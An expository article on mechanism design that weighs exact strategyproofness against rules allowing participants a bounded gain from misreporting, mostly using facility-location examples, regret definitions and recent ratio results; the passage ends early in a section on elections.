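# Allowing a bounded gain from misreporting: social cost against regret in mechanism design

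## Why truthful reporting can be costly, and what a bounded gain means

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and computer science, studies rules for making collective decisions when each participant knows something the decision-maker does not. Such a rule, called a *mechanism*, maps participants' reports about what they want to an outcome, with or without payments. Examples include auctions, elections, the assignment of pupils to schools, and a town council's method of choosing a library site by asking residents where to build it. Participants usually know how the mechanism works, and some may do better by sending a *misreport*, a report that differs from their true preference.

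The classical approach is to use only *strategyproof* mechanisms, under which no participant can gain from misreporting, whatever the others report. Participants then have no reason to study the rule or guess one another's plans. But few rules are strategyproof, and for some problems all of them lead to far worse decisions than a planner who knew the true preferences would make. Some designers therefore let participants gain from lying, but never by more than a small amount, epsilon. Lubin and Parkes (2012), in *Approximate Strategyproofness*, observe that moving from theory to practice often requires some relaxation of this kind.

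Placing facilities on a line is a simple example of the conflict. Each of n people has a *peak*, the point in the interval [0, 1] where they would most like a facility, and the mechanism chooses locations for K identical facilities. A person's cost is the distance from their peak to the nearest facility. The *social cost* is the sum of these costs, computed from the true peaks rather than the reported ones. (Some papers divide the sum by n, which doesn't affect comparisons between rules. Others weight some people more than others, which can.) Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013) made this problem a test case for mechanisms without payments in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*. They also suggest interpretations beyond geography, such as a peak that represents the income tax rate a citizen favours, between 0% and 50%. If the planner could charge people, a payment scheme called Vickrey–Clarke–Groves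 would make truth-telling optimal and still minimize social cost. But ethics or law often rules out payments, as in politics or organ donation, and without them truth-telling can conflict with minimizing social cost.

### One facility: nothing to trade

Five people have peaks at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and share a single facility. Placing it at the median report, 0.4, minimizes social cost, because a small move in either direction would bring it closer to two people and take it further from three.

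The median is also strategyproof. The person at 0.7 wants the facility further right, but any report above 0.4 leaves the median where it is, and any report below 0.4 moves it left, away from 0.7.

A person's menu is the set of locations where they could get a facility by varying their own report while everyone else's reports stay fixed. *On the Power of Deterministic Mechanisms for Facility Location Games* (Fotakis and Tzamos, 2012) calls this an image set. For the person at 0.7, the menu runs from 0.2 to 0.4. A rule is strategyproof exactly when it always gives each person the location on their menu nearest to the peak they report, because no other report can then get them a better location. The median rule does this for everyone.

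So with one facility, a planner who wants to minimize the sum of distances can build at the median peak, and no one gains by misreporting. The median is one of a larger family of strategyproof rules, the generalized median rules. But a planner who wants to minimize the largest individual cost should build midway between the two outermost peaks, and Procaccia and Tennenholtz point out that a person at either end can then pull the facility closer by exaggerating.

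### Two facilities: the price of exactness

If we ignore incentives, placing two facilities is hardly more difficult than placing one. We sort the peaks and consider each of the n − 1 ways to cut the list into a left group and a right group. For each cut, we put a facility at the median of each group, and we keep the cut with the lowest social cost. But the reports determine the cut, and people care which side of it they fall on, so they may gain by misreporting.

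One rule that avoids the problem places a facility at the leftmost report and another at the rightmost. Nobody gains by lying under this two-extremes rule, because the people at the ends already have a facility at their peaks, and a person in between can only push a facility outwards, further from their own peak. But the rule can raise the social cost. If the peaks are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, it builds at 0 and 1, and the three people in the middle each travel 0.5, for a social cost of 1.5. With facilities at 0.5 and 1, only the person at 0 would have to travel, and the social cost would be 0.5, a third of what it is under the exactly strategyproof rule.

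The *approximation ratio* of a mechanism is the worst such ratio over all profiles, where a *profile* is a complete list of peaks. For two extremes it is n − 2. To see why it is no worse, suppose two facilities are placed anywhere. Among the two people at the ends and any one person between them, at least two must share a facility, and their costs add up to at least the distance between them. That distance is at least the distance from the middle person to the nearer end, which is the middle person's cost under two extremes. Each of the n − 2 people between the ends therefore has a cost no greater than the optimal social cost. The people at the ends have zero cost, so the total is at most n − 2 times the optimum.

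Fotakis and Tzamos proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule can do better than two extremes. For five or more people on the real line, any such rule with a finite ratio must either be two extremes or have a dictator, one fixed person who always gets a facility at their own peak. To see why having a dictator doesn't help, suppose the dictator is at 0, one person is at 1, and the remaining n − 2 people are at a point t very close to 0. The optimum builds at t and 1, for a social cost of t. A rule with a dictator must build one facility at 0, so it either places the other near the crowd, leaving the person at 1 with a long journey, or leaves all n − 2 people in the crowd travelling t each. For small enough t, either choice gives a social cost at least n − 2 times the optimum.

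Fotakis and Tzamos also proved that with three or more facilities, no deterministic strategyproof rule that is anonymous (one that ignores who sent which report) has a bounded ratio, even when there is just one more person than there are facilities. With three facilities and four people, for example, every such rule has profiles on which its social cost is a thousand or even a million times the optimum.

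These results are for deterministic rules, and a planner who randomizes can do much better. A randomized rule counts as strategyproof if no misreport lowers a person's *expected* cost. The Proportional mechanism picks one person at random, picks a second with probability proportional to their distance from the first, and builds at both peaks. Its ratio is 4 however many people take part, and nobody improved on it for sixteen years. Ma and Peng (2026), in *Breaking the 4-Approximation Barrier in Strategyproof Two-Facility Location*, lowered the ratio to 11/3 by running Proportional with probability 2/3 and otherwise drawing a pair of people with probability proportional to the distance between them. On the five-person profile above, their mixture has an expected social cost of 0.69, against 1.5 for two extremes. Its worst-case guarantee is better than that of two extremes only with six or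 more people, since the ratio for two extremes is n − 2, which is 3 for five people. They also proved that no randomized strategyproof rule for two facilities can have a ratio below about 1.207. For larger numbers of facilities, the survey by Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021), *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, lists a randomized strategyproof rule with ratio n. Randomization considerably reduces the extra social cost of exact strategyproofness but doesn't eliminate it, so a fair case for allowing a bounded gain from misreporting has to show an improvement over randomized rules as well as two extremes.

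### How the cheapest placement rewards a lie

The obvious alternative is to treat the reports as true and build wherever the total distance is smallest. We call this the *cost-minimizing rule* and break ties in favour of the placement further to the left. With peaks 0, 0, 0.45 and 1, it builds at 0 and 1. The person at 0.45 is 0.45 away from the nearer location and everybody else is at distance 0, so the social cost is 0.45. Grouping that person with the one at 1 would give a social cost of 0.55.

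Now suppose the person at 0.45 reports 0.51. On the reported peaks, grouping this person with the one at 1 has a lower cost (0.49) than grouping them with the two at 0 (0.51). Any location from 0.51 to 1 gives the pair the same total cost, and the tie-break selects 0.51. The misreporter's true cost falls from 0.45 to 0.06. The person at 1, who previously had a facility at their own location, must now travel 0.49, and the true social cost rises from 0.45 to 0.55.

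By varying their report, the person at 0.45 could get a facility at 0 or anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The closest location on this menu was 0.5, only 0.05 away, but reporting honestly left them 0.45 from the nearest facility. A tiny change in one report moves the cut between the groups, which makes the facilities jump.

If the third peak were at 0.49, reporting 0.5 would cut that person's cost from 0.49 to 0.01, a factor of 49, and the factor grows without limit as the peak approaches the flip at 0.5. *Constant-Approximate and Constant-Strategyproof Two-Facility Location* (Fullerton, Hu and Plaxton, 2025) uses a similar four-person profile to prove that no constant factor bounds the gain from lying under this rule. Even with ninety-eight people at 0 instead of two, the person at 0.49 could gain just as much from the same lie.

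### What "at most epsilon" can mean

*Regret* puts a number on the temptation. Write x for the profile of true peaks, f(x) for the facilities that mechanism f builds, and c(f(x), xᵢ) for the distance from person i's peak to the nearest of them. Then

regretᵢ(x) = max over all reports r of [ c(f(x), xᵢ) − c(f(r, x₋ᵢ), xᵢ) ],

where f(r, x₋ᵢ) is the outcome when person i reports r and the others report as before. Regret is never negative, because r may be the truth. In the profile 0, 0, 0.45, 1 the best lie is 0.5, so the third person's regret is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. Reporting 0.51 captured 0.39 of it.

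A mechanism is *epsilon-strategyproof* if regret is at most epsilon for every participant and every profile. Strategyproofness is the case where epsilon is zero. For example, suppose a rule places one facility at the average of n reports. A single report can shift the average by at most 1/n, so nobody can gain more than 1/n, and with a hundred people the rule is 0.01-strategyproof. The median is still better, because it has a lower social cost and is exactly strategyproof. Mennle and Seuken (2015), in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms*, use this condition to measure a mechanism's manipulability, and look for the mechanisms that best trade manipulability against another goal such as efficiency or fairness.

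However, "a gain of at most epsilon" can be defined in several ways, so the guarantees in two papers may be quite different even if both limit the gain to a small amount.

The bound on the gain from lying can be additive, as in the definition above, or multiplicative. Fullerton and colleagues use a multiplicative bound, under which no lie may reduce a person's cost by more than a constant factor. With a factor of 2, a person whose cost is 0.4 when honest may gain up to 0.2 by lying, and a person whose cost is 0.002 may gain only 0.001. With an additive bound of 0.01, the first person may gain at most 0.01, while the second may eliminate their cost entirely. No constant factor permits a lie that reduces a positive cost to zero. The multiplicative bound also doesn't depend on units, whereas an additive epsilon is meaningful only relative to the length of the line. But the multiplicative bound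 is very demanding. Fullerton and colleagues note that for two facilities on a line, the approximation ratio must still grow in proportion to n under any constant factor, so they go on to allow facilities off the line.

Another choice is between the worst case and an average. Suppose three people have peaks 0, 0 and 1, and a fourth person's peak x is equally likely to fall anywhere in [0, 1]. Under the cost-minimizing rule, the fourth person can gain only if x lies between 0.25 and 0.5, where reporting 0.5 saves them 2x − 0.5. Averaged over x, the regret is 1/16. In the worst case, as x approaches 0.5 from below, the regret approaches 0.5, eight times the average. *Expected regret* is this kind of average, taken over a distribution of whole profiles. Golowich, Narasimhan and Parkes, in *Deep Learning for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, train neural networks to place facilities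 while holding expected regret close to zero, and estimate it from sampled profiles and a finite list of misreports. If expected regret were exactly zero under a distribution that can produce every profile, the mechanism would be strategyproof except on a set of profiles with probability zero. A small positive expected regret still allows large gains from lying on rare profiles.

A worst-case bound holds whether or not the other participants tell the truth, because it covers every possible list of reports. An expected-regret figure applies only when they report truthfully, since it averages over reports drawn from the distribution of true peaks. If some of them lie, the mechanism receives a different mix of reports, and the average no longer describes anyone's incentives.

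A weaker requirement still is that a mechanism be *Bayesian incentive compatible*, meaning that truth-telling is best on average when the others are truthful and their peaks come from a known distribution. People must choose their lie before they know what the others have reported, so lying can hurt them on average. For the person at 0.45, suppose that the other three peaks are 0, 0 and 1 one time in ten, and 0, 0 and 0.8 the other nine times. In the common case, the cost-minimizing rule builds at 0.45 if this person is honest. Reporting 0.5 saves 0.40 in the rare case and loses 0.05 in the common one, an average loss of 0.005. Every other lie also loses on average, so honesty is this person's best policy on average. Expected regret is still 0.04, because it is calculated as if the liar knew which case had arisen. Whether that standard is too harsh depends on how much participants can find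 out before they report.

Finally, the slack may depend on the number of participants. Azevedo and Budish, in *Strategyproofness in the Large*, require truth-telling to be within epsilon of optimal once the market is large enough. The average rule behaves this way because its slack shrinks as 1/n. The cost-minimizing rule with two facilities does not if the bound must hold on every profile, as the example with ninety-eight people at 0 showed.

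### Reading epsilon against what people pay

Whether an additive epsilon of 0.001 on an interval of length 1 is negligible depends on the social cost it is compared with. Golowich and colleagues report results for five people with peaks spread uniformly over [0, 1]. With one facility, their network's average cost per person was 0.201 and its estimated regret was 0.0003, about 0.15% of the cost. With four facilities, the average cost was 0.0177 and the estimated regret was 0.0024, nearly 14% of the cost. They describe the regret as often negligibly small, which seems fair in the one-facility case.

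The size of epsilon relative to the cost can vary even more. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*, Thach, Liu and colleagues (2025) let the designer fix epsilon in advance as a threshold on estimated regret. In their test problems, the cost is a weighted average of the participants' costs. The lowest attainable average is about 0.209 with one facility and ten people spread uniformly, and 0.0011 with four facilities and five people crowded towards one end of the interval. A threshold of 0.001 would be under half a percent of the cost in the first problem and about nine tenths of it in the second.

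Expected regret and a worst-case limit on gain should be compared with different average costs. With five people and four facilities, the optimal placement puts facilities at four of the peaks, and the remaining person travels the smallest gap between neighbours. For uniform peaks that gap is 1/24 on average, or about 0.042. Dividing it by five gives the 0.0083 that Golowich and colleagues report for the cost-minimizing rule, although in each profile one person travels the whole gap and the other four travel nothing. Expected regret should be compared with 0.0083, because it also averages over the many profiles in which a given person has nothing to gain. A worst-case limit on gain should be compared with 0.042, the average cost to the person who has a reason to lie.

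Epsilon also limits only the liar's gain, and other people's losses can be much larger. Suppose the peaks are 0, 0, 0.26 and 1 under the cost-minimizing rule. If the third person reports honestly, the facilities go at 0 and 1, and the social cost is 0.26. Reporting 0.5 instead moves the second facility from 1 to 0.5, which lowers that person's cost from 0.26 to 0.24. The cost to the person at 1 rises from 0 to 0.5, so the true social cost nearly triples to 0.74, even though the liar gains only 0.02. The low social costs reported for mechanisms with slack generally assume truthful reports, so they hold only if people don't misreport for gains of that size.

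## The case for exact strategyproofness

A planner who uses an exactly strategyproof rule can expect truthful reports as long as people don't lie when lying gains them nothing. The planner doesn't need to assume anything about what people know of each other, how well they have studied the rule, or how much effort they would spend on a small gain.

Azevedo and Budish (2011) stress that the designer of a strategyproof mechanism needs no knowledge of participants' preferences or beliefs. Bayesian incentive compatibility does require such knowledge. In the earlier example, the person at 0.45 did best by reporting honestly because the other peaks were 0, 0 and 1 only one time in ten. If the true frequency were one in eight, that person would gain about 0.006 on average by reporting 0.5, so a planner who slightly misjudged the frequency would have chosen a rule that rewards lying. Lubin and Parkes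 call such mechanisms fragile for this reason, and add that most practitioners consider their predictions of behaviour too unreliable to guide a design.

With a strategyproof rule, the planner can also tell everyone to report the truth, and this advice is right for each person whatever the others report. If the rule allows a small gain from misreporting, the planner can promise only that no one will gain more than epsilon by lying, and a resident may reasonably ask which lie would gain that much.

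Rules that reward lying raise a fairness concern, because the gains go to people who know enough to find them. Under the cost-minimizing rule, the person at 0.45 has to know roughly where the others are to find a lie that helps. A less informed person in the same position would tell the truth and travel much further. A strategyproof rule does not disadvantage the less informed. Lubin and Parkes note that public officials cited this as a significant benefit when they adopted deferred acceptance for assigning pupils to high schools. The argument is weaker against a rule with a small epsilon, since the well informed can then gain little, although their lies may still harm honest people a lot.

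Truthful reports are also useful as data. A town that asks residents for their peaks may want to reuse the answers to plan a bus route or revise the rule. A limit on the gain from lying doesn't limit the size of the lie. Suppose a rule builds at the average of a hundred reports, the average is 0.5, and one resident has a peak at 0.6. Reporting 1 instead moves the facility only 0.004 closer to that resident's peak, but it puts an error of 0.4 into the data.

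### The revelation principle

A more general argument for exactness covers every possible mechanism. It rests on the revelation principle, which Allan Gibbard introduced in 1973. The simplest form of the principle concerns *dominant strategies*, which are ways of choosing one's report that do at least as well as any other, whatever the other participants do.

For example, suppose a planner builds 0.1 to the right of the median report, and residents may name any point they like. Everyone's dominant strategy is to name a point 0.1 to the left of their peak. The planner could instead ask for true peaks, subtract 0.1 from each, and apply the original rule. The facility would end up in the same place, and nobody would have a reason to lie. The general proof follows the same steps:

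1. Take any mechanism M, and suppose each person i has a dominant strategy, which is to send the report sᵢ(xᵢ) when their peak is xᵢ.
2. Define a new mechanism M′ that takes reported peaks, converts each reported peak xᵢ into sᵢ(xᵢ), and runs M on the results.
3. Suppose a person with peak xᵢ could gain under M′ by reporting some other peak r. Then under M the same person could gain by sending sᵢ(r) instead of sᵢ(xᵢ), which contradicts the assumption that sᵢ is a dominant strategy.
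4. So M′ is strategyproof, and with truthful reports it produces the same outcome on every profile as M did when people played their dominant strategies.

Suppose a rule allows a bounded gain from misreporting and, when everyone reports truthfully, has a lower social cost than any truthful rule. If people misreport to get that gain and settle into an equilibrium, a truthful rule could have produced the same outcome. The planner gets the lower social cost only if people forgo available gains, and whether they do is an empirical question.

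The strength of this argument depends on the equilibrium concept. Under most rules with slack, people have no dominant strategy, since the best lie depends on what others report. Economists then usually predict a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each person's strategy is best on average, given their beliefs and the others' strategies. The construction still works, but step 3 holds only on average, so M′ is Bayesian incentive compatible and may not be strategyproof. The principle therefore does not rule out that a rule with slack, even when people exploit it, has a lower social cost than every strategyproof rule. M′ would do as well as the rule with slack, but supporters of exactness have already rejected Bayesian incentive compatible rules as too fragile.

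Sometimes the equilibrium of a rule with slack matches a strategyproof rule. Suppose a planner builds a facility at the average of a hundred reports between 0 and 1, with seventy people at 0 and thirty at 0.4. If everyone is honest, the facility goes at 0.12. Each of the thirty can move it 0.006 closer by reporting 1, and if they all do, it goes at 0.30. The seventy at 0 can't pull it back because they are already reporting the lowest number allowed. The social cost rises from 16.8 to 24, although nobody could gain more than 0.01 by lying alone. For any profile, the equilibrium location is the median of the hundred true peaks and ninety-nine fixed points at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 0.99, and choosing that median is itself a strategyproof rule. If the planner expects people to exploit the average rule, the ordinary median is a better choice, with a social cost of 12.

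The revelation principle also assumes that misreporting has no cost. Kephart and Conitzer (2021) point out in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs* that it can fail when misreporting is costly, or when some people cannot imitate others. The failure occurs in step 3. To imitate someone with peak r, a person sends sᵢ(r) under M but r under M′. If the two reports carry different costs, a lie that wasn't worthwhile under M may be worthwhile under M′. If a town asks for proof of address, for example, some lies become costly, and slack may then achieve something that no truthful rule can.

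### What exact rules can do

With one facility, the planner can choose from a large family of exact rules. Hervé Moulin described them all in 1980. They are the generalized median rules, and Golowich and colleagues write them in this form:

f(x) = min over all groups S of max{ a(S), the largest xᵢ among the members of S }.

The designer fixes a number a(S) in [0, 1] for every group S of participants, including the empty group. The facility goes at a(S) if everyone in S reports 0 and everyone else reports 1. Adding members to S never raises a(S). Any deterministic strategyproof rule that builds at the common peak when everybody agrees has this form for some choice of the numbers.

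With an odd number of people, setting a(S) to 0 for every majority and 1 for every smaller group gives the ordinary median. If a(S) is 0 whenever S contains person 1, and 1 otherwise, person 1 is a dictator. If a(S) is 0 for groups that hold at least half of the total weight, and 1 otherwise, the rule is a weighted median, which minimizes the weighted sum of distances. So with one facility, a planner can require exact strategyproofness without increasing this sum, even when some people count more than others. Setting a(S) = 1 − |S|/n, where |S| is the number of people in S, gives the strategyproof rule that reproduces the equilibrium of the average rule.

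To see why all these rules are strategyproof, hold everyone else's reports fixed and let person i report r. The formula reduces to min{A, max{B, r}}, where A comes from the groups without person i and B from the groups with them. The facility is placed at r if r lies between B and A, and otherwise at the endpoint nearer to r. Person i's menu is therefore the interval from B to A, and an honest report gets them the point in it nearest to their peak.

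To place several facilities, the designer can run a separate rule of this kind for each one. Suppose a person gains by lying, and after the lie their nearest facility is the one rule k places. That facility is closer to them than any facility was when they were honest, including the one rule k placed then. So the lie would also have helped them under rule k alone, which is impossible because rule k is strategyproof. The argument does not apply to the cost-minimizing rule, which places its facilities jointly.

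The simplest members of this family are the percentile rules, which place each facility at a fixed rank among the reports. Two extremes is one such rule, and another, for five people, places the facilities at the second and fourth lowest reports. If the peaks are uniform on [0, 1], the average cost per person is 0.083 under the second rule and 0.1 under two extremes, while Golowich and colleagues put the lowest attainable average at 0.071. But two extremes does better in the worst case. With one person at 0 and four at 1, the second rule puts both facilities at 1, so the person at 0 must travel a distance of 1, although a social cost of zero was possible. Its approximation ratio is therefore unbounded, while that of two extremes is 3.

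### Searching among exact rules by computer

A generalized median rule for n people has 2ⁿ numbers a(S), one for each group S, which are too many to adjust individually as n grows. MoulinNet, a neural network that Golowich and colleagues built in 2018, computes a(S) from a list of n entries, +1 for each person in S and −1 for everyone else. Its output is a minimum of maxima of weighted sums of these entries. None of the weights can be positive, so adding someone to a group never raises a(S).

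Sorting the reports makes the rule fast to compute. Among all groups with the same rightmost member, the one that includes everybody up to that person has the smallest a(S), so only n groups matter. For K facilities, MoulinNet uses K copies of the network, each with its own weights, and training adjusts the weights to lower the average social cost on sampled profiles. The rule is strategyproof at every stage of training, so nobody has to estimate its regret.

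Golowich and colleagues also proved that, if the peaks are independent, the number of sampled profiles needed to find a nearly optimal rule in this family grows only polynomially with n and K. With one facility, MoulinNet can approximate any rule in Moulin's family as closely as desired. With more than one, it can represent only rules that use a separate median for each facility, and in their tests its social cost was close to that of the best percentile rule.

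Rogowski and Dziubiński (2026), in *Search and Verification for Strategyproof Facility Location on Metric Graphs*, search a much less explored space. They place one facility on a network of streets, where people and the facility can be anywhere along a street. On a network with a loop, there is no median to choose. When everyone is on the loop, any deterministic strategyproof rule that can reach every location is a dictatorship, so the planner has to randomize. A standard choice is random dictatorship, which builds at the peak of a person drawn at random. Its ratio is at most 2 − 2/n for n people, or 4/3 for three. For three people on a cycle, the best earlier rule picks each report with probability proportional to the length of the arc between the other two, and has a ratio of 5/4.

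Rogowski and Dziubiński represent a randomized rule as a mixture of simple deterministic rules, such as "build at person 2's report" or "build at this corner". They divide the space of profiles into small cells, and within each cell the probability of using each deterministic rule is a linear function of the reported positions. For example, the median of three people on a line has six cells, one for each order of the reports, and in each cell it always builds at the middle person's report. Expected cost is a sum of probabilities multiplied by distances. The probabilities and distances are both linear on small enough pieces, so the expected cost is quadratic on each piece.

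Strategyproofness can be proved exactly. A rule is strategyproof if, for every person, profile and lie, the person's cost from lying minus their cost from being honest is not negative. A computer can check this in exact arithmetic with a finite number of tests on quadratic functions. If the rule passes, the proof covers all of the infinitely many profiles and lies. If it fails, the program returns a profile and a lie that lowers someone's cost.

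Rogowski and Dziubiński gave the mathematical framework to large language models to find candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the search, choosing tasks and writing search procedures over more than a hundred experiments. Every rule had to pass the separate exact check, so the guarantees don't depend on the quality of Claude's reasoning.

They computed lower bounds as well, which hold for all strategyproof rules on a network. For these they restricted reports and facilities to a finite set of points, chosen so that the restriction cannot make the best ratio any worse. The best rule is then the solution of a linear program, and a solution to its dual proves that no strategyproof rule has a ratio below a certain number. Some of the results of Rogowski and Dziubiński are as follows:

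| Network | People | Random dictatorship | Best certified rule | Lower bound for all strategyproof rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 3 | 1.3333 | 1.1075 | 1.0591 |
| Cycle | 4 | 1.5000 | 1.2503 | 1.0891 |
| Two hubs joined by three equal paths | 3 | 1.3333 | 1.2028 | 1.0782 |
| Two square loops sharing an edge | 3 | 1.3333 | 1.2511 | 1.0636 |
| Two square loops sharing a corner | 3 | 1.3333 | 1.2500 | 1.0447 |

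For three people on a cycle, the certified rule reduces the worst-case excess over the lowest possible cost from 25% to under 11%, and no strategyproof rule can reduce it below about 5.9%. A second search suggests that most of the remaining gap can be closed. It imposes a condition stronger than strategyproofness, that a person's expected cost never falls as their report moves further from the truth along a shortest path. This condition reduces to a finite list of linear constraints, so a linear program can search for good rules directly. The program returned the earlier rule with ratio 5/4 on its coarsest grid and a rule with a ratio of about 1.0723 on its finest. The 1.0723 figure comes from floating-point arithmetic, and only rules from some of the coarser grids have passed the exact check.

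The study also found that a published rule for three people on a cycle, supposed to be strategyproof with a ratio of 7/6, is not strategyproof. On a cycle of length 8 with peaks at 0, 3 and 4, the person at 0 can report 1 and lower their expected cost from 2.897 to 2.879. The gain is only 0.6% of that person's cost, small enough for a proof by hand to miss, so a designer who wants exactness for its own sake has a good reason to want machine-checked proofs too.

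The certified rules cover one facility and three or four people, and a single check could take hours. Rogowski and Dziubiński note that several facilities would require a new way of representing the outcomes. This leaves open the multi-facility problem, where requiring exact strategyproofness raises social cost the most.

### Several facilities

Critics of exactness can point to the results of Fotakis and Tzamos for several facilities. These are theorems, so no future discovery can improve on them for the deterministic rules they cover, but they don't cover randomized rules or average social cost. Golowich and colleagues note that nobody has a complete description of the strategyproof rules for several facilities, so the social cost of the known families may overstate the social cost that exactness requires.

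A result from August 2026 supports this reply. Until then, the best guaranteed ratio for three facilities and n people was n − 1, and whether a constant ratio was possible had been an open question since 2010. *Anchoring for Truthfulness* (Aziz, Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) answered it with a rule whose ratio is at most 8. The rule places one facility at the report of a person drawn at random. It then draws a pair of other people and places the remaining two facilities at their reports, where the probability of drawing a pair is proportional to the product of the two resulting gaps between neighbouring facilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol discovered the rule and proved the results, and the three researchers verified them.

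*Product Gap Mechanisms for Multi-Facility Location* (Jia, 2026) lowered the ratio to 6 by drawing all three people at once, again with probability proportional to the product of the gaps. Suppose four people are at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Leaving out the person at 0.1 gives gaps of 0.4 and 0.6, with a product of 0.24 and a social cost of 0.1. Leaving out the person at 1 gives gaps of 0.1 and 0.3, with a product of 0.03 and a social cost of 0.6. The rule is therefore eight times as likely to make the first choice as the second. Its expected social cost is 0.16, against a minimum of 0.1. The new guarantee improves on n − 1 only when there are eight or more people.

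Jia also independently found and studied the two-facility mixture that Ma and Peng had published. On a line, the best fixed mixing probability lowers the ratio from 11/3 to about 3.519.

These rules are strategyproof only in expectation, so their guarantee, unlike the median's, assumes that people judge a lottery over locations by its average distance.

There is also a limit to how far undiscovered strategyproof rules could lower the ratio. Ma and Peng's lower bound of 1.207 for two facilities comes from a profile with m people at 0, m at 1 and about 0.59m at 0.5. The social cost is lowest with the facilities at 0 and 1, which leaves everyone in the middle 0.5 away. Suppose one of the middle people reports a location very far away. The optimal placement for the new reports puts one facility there and the other at 0.5, where the person who lied really is. A strategyproof rule must prevent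 this gain, either by sometimes placing a facility at 0.5 before the lie or by sometimes not placing one there after it. Even the best compromise has a social cost 20.7% above the minimum on one of the two profiles. The best possible ratio for two facilities is therefore between 1.207 and 3.519.

Neither of the new three-facility rules remains strategyproof with four or more facilities. Jia proved that the product-gap rule still has a ratio of 2K for K facilities when everyone is truthful, but on some profiles a person can gain by lying. The best known ratio for an exactly strategyproof rule is still n, the number of people. A planner placing four facilities for a hundred people can therefore choose a strategyproof rule with a worst-case ratio of 100, or the product-gap rule, whose ratio of 8 is guaranteed only if people tell the truth even when they could gain by lying.

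## The case for tolerating a small gain

A planner who tolerates a small gain from lying expects people to tell the truth anyway. Schummer (1999), in *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation*, built a theory on the single premise that players with little to gain from manipulating a rule will not bother. To find a profitable lie, a person may have to pay for information about the others or do a difficult calculation, and a small gain may not justify the expense or effort. Someone who values honesty may also feel enough guilt to outweigh a small gain. Birrell and Pass (2011), in *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, add that a cautious voter who doesn't know how others will vote may pass up a lie with a small expected benefit.

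The survey by Lubin and Parkes combines these reasons into one number, the cost C of manipulating a rule. If worst-case regret is at most C, nobody can gain on net by lying, whatever they believe about the others. The planner has to estimate C but, unlike under Bayesian incentive compatibility, doesn't need to know anyone's beliefs.

The size of C depends on the rule. Under the cost-minimizing rule, a resident needs some knowledge of the other reports to find a good lie. But if a rule builds at the average of a hundred reports, a resident with a peak at 0.9 can be fairly sure that the average will be lower, and can gain 0.001 without research or calculation by reporting 1. Only a preference for honesty, or indifference to so small a gain, would keep that resident truthful.

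### Dividing two goods

Schummer's main example is an exchange economy with two people and two goods. A planner must divide one unit of rice and one unit of oil between Ann and Ben. Each person's utility is λ times their rice plus (1 − λ) times their oil, where λ is a number between 0 and 1 known only to that person, so someone who gets everything has a utility of 1. The planner wants an efficient division, one where neither person could be made better off without making the other worse off. Schummer had proved in 1997 that an efficient strategyproof rule must give everything to the same person, whatever the two report.

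Now let people gain a little by lying. Schummer measures the gain in goods, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. In the simplest version, no lie may benefit a person more than an extra ε of rice would. With ε = 0.1, the following rule is efficient and meets this limit:

- If Ben's reported λ is at least as high as Ann's, he gets 0.2 of the rice and she gets everything else.
- Otherwise, the planner works out which loss of oil would be exactly as bad for Ann as losing 0.1 of the rice, and gives Ben that much oil. (If all the oil is not enough, Ben gets some rice as well.)

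Suppose Ann's λ is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1. Ann values rice nine times as much as oil, so losing 0.9 of the oil is as bad for her as losing 0.1 of the rice. Ben gets 0.9 of the oil, which gives him a utility of 0.81, and Ann keeps a utility of 0.91.

Neither Ann nor Ben can gain more than the equivalent of 0.1 of rice by lying. In the first case, Ann loses 0.2 of rice. She could switch to the second case by exaggerating her taste for rice, but the planner would then take oil worth at least 0.1 of rice to her. In the second case, her loss is worth only 0.1 of rice to her, so even getting everything would gain her no more than that. Ben's report only determines which of two bundles he gets. In the first case, he already gets the one he prefers. In the second, his bundle is worth at least 0.1 of rice to him, and lying would get him 0.2.

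If all values of λ are equally likely, Ben's average utility is about 0.18. An efficient strategyproof rule that favoured Ann would give him zero, and a fixed gift of 0.1 of rice would give him 0.05. If the planner also allows gains worth up to 0.1 of oil, another of Schummer's rules raises Ben's average to about 0.34.

Schummer admits that these rules are unfair. Under the first, Ann's average utility is 0.93, and for most pairs of preferences both people would rather have her bundle than Ben's. The planner cannot do better with slack in rice alone. Schummer proved that when ε is less than a fifth of the rice, any efficient rule within the limit always gives the same person all but 2ε of the rice. Under any such rule, one of the two people does no better than they would in Ben's position here.

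Schummer concludes that the impossibility theorem is not robust, because for any positive ε, however small, there are preferences for which Ben gets all the oil, while at ε = 0 he never gets anything. But these preferences become rarer as ε shrinks, so Ben's average utility falls gradually to zero. With ε = 0.001, Ann must value rice at least a thousand times as much as oil before Ben gets all the oil, and his average utility is only about 0.004.

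The same idea works for two voters who choose among three outcomes, X, Y and Z, by lottery. An efficient strategyproof rule must always pick the same voter's favourite. Schummer's alternative guarantees the first voter a lottery they like at least as much as an 80% chance of their favourite and a 10% chance of each of the others. Suppose this voter's utilities are 1 for X, 0.75 for Y and 0 for Z, and the second voter likes Y best. The guarantee is worth 0.875 to the first voter, the same as a coin toss between X and Y, so the rule uses that coin toss. Honest reporting always gives the first voter at least 0.8, so lying can gain them at most 0.2. When the first voter ranks the outcomes X, Y, Z and the second ranks them Y, Z, X, the second voter's average utility is 0.41, compared with zero if the first were a dictator.

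Allowing a small gain from misreporting can be less unfair when there are more people. *Fairness and incentives in combinatorial assignment* (2026) describes a rule for assigning bundles of goods that is efficient, approximately incentive compatible, and treats people with the same preferences equally. The rule starts from a benchmark allocation for an infinitely large population. It then considers the best feasible allocations for the actual population and selects one closest to the benchmark.

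Other problems have similar impossibility theorems. In *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (2026), voters approve projects and a rule divides a budget among them. No strategyproof rule can be efficient and also guarantee every voter some spending on a project they approve. The study therefore uses a multiplicative bound on the gain from lying, called the incentive ratio.

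### Elections with many voters

Birrell and Pass apply the idea to elections. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a deterministic voting rule that can elect any of three or more candidates is strategyproof only if one voter is a dictator. Randomizing helps little, because Gibbard proved in 1977 that a strategyproof randomized rule must be a lottery over rules that each either depend on a single voter or choose between only two candidates.

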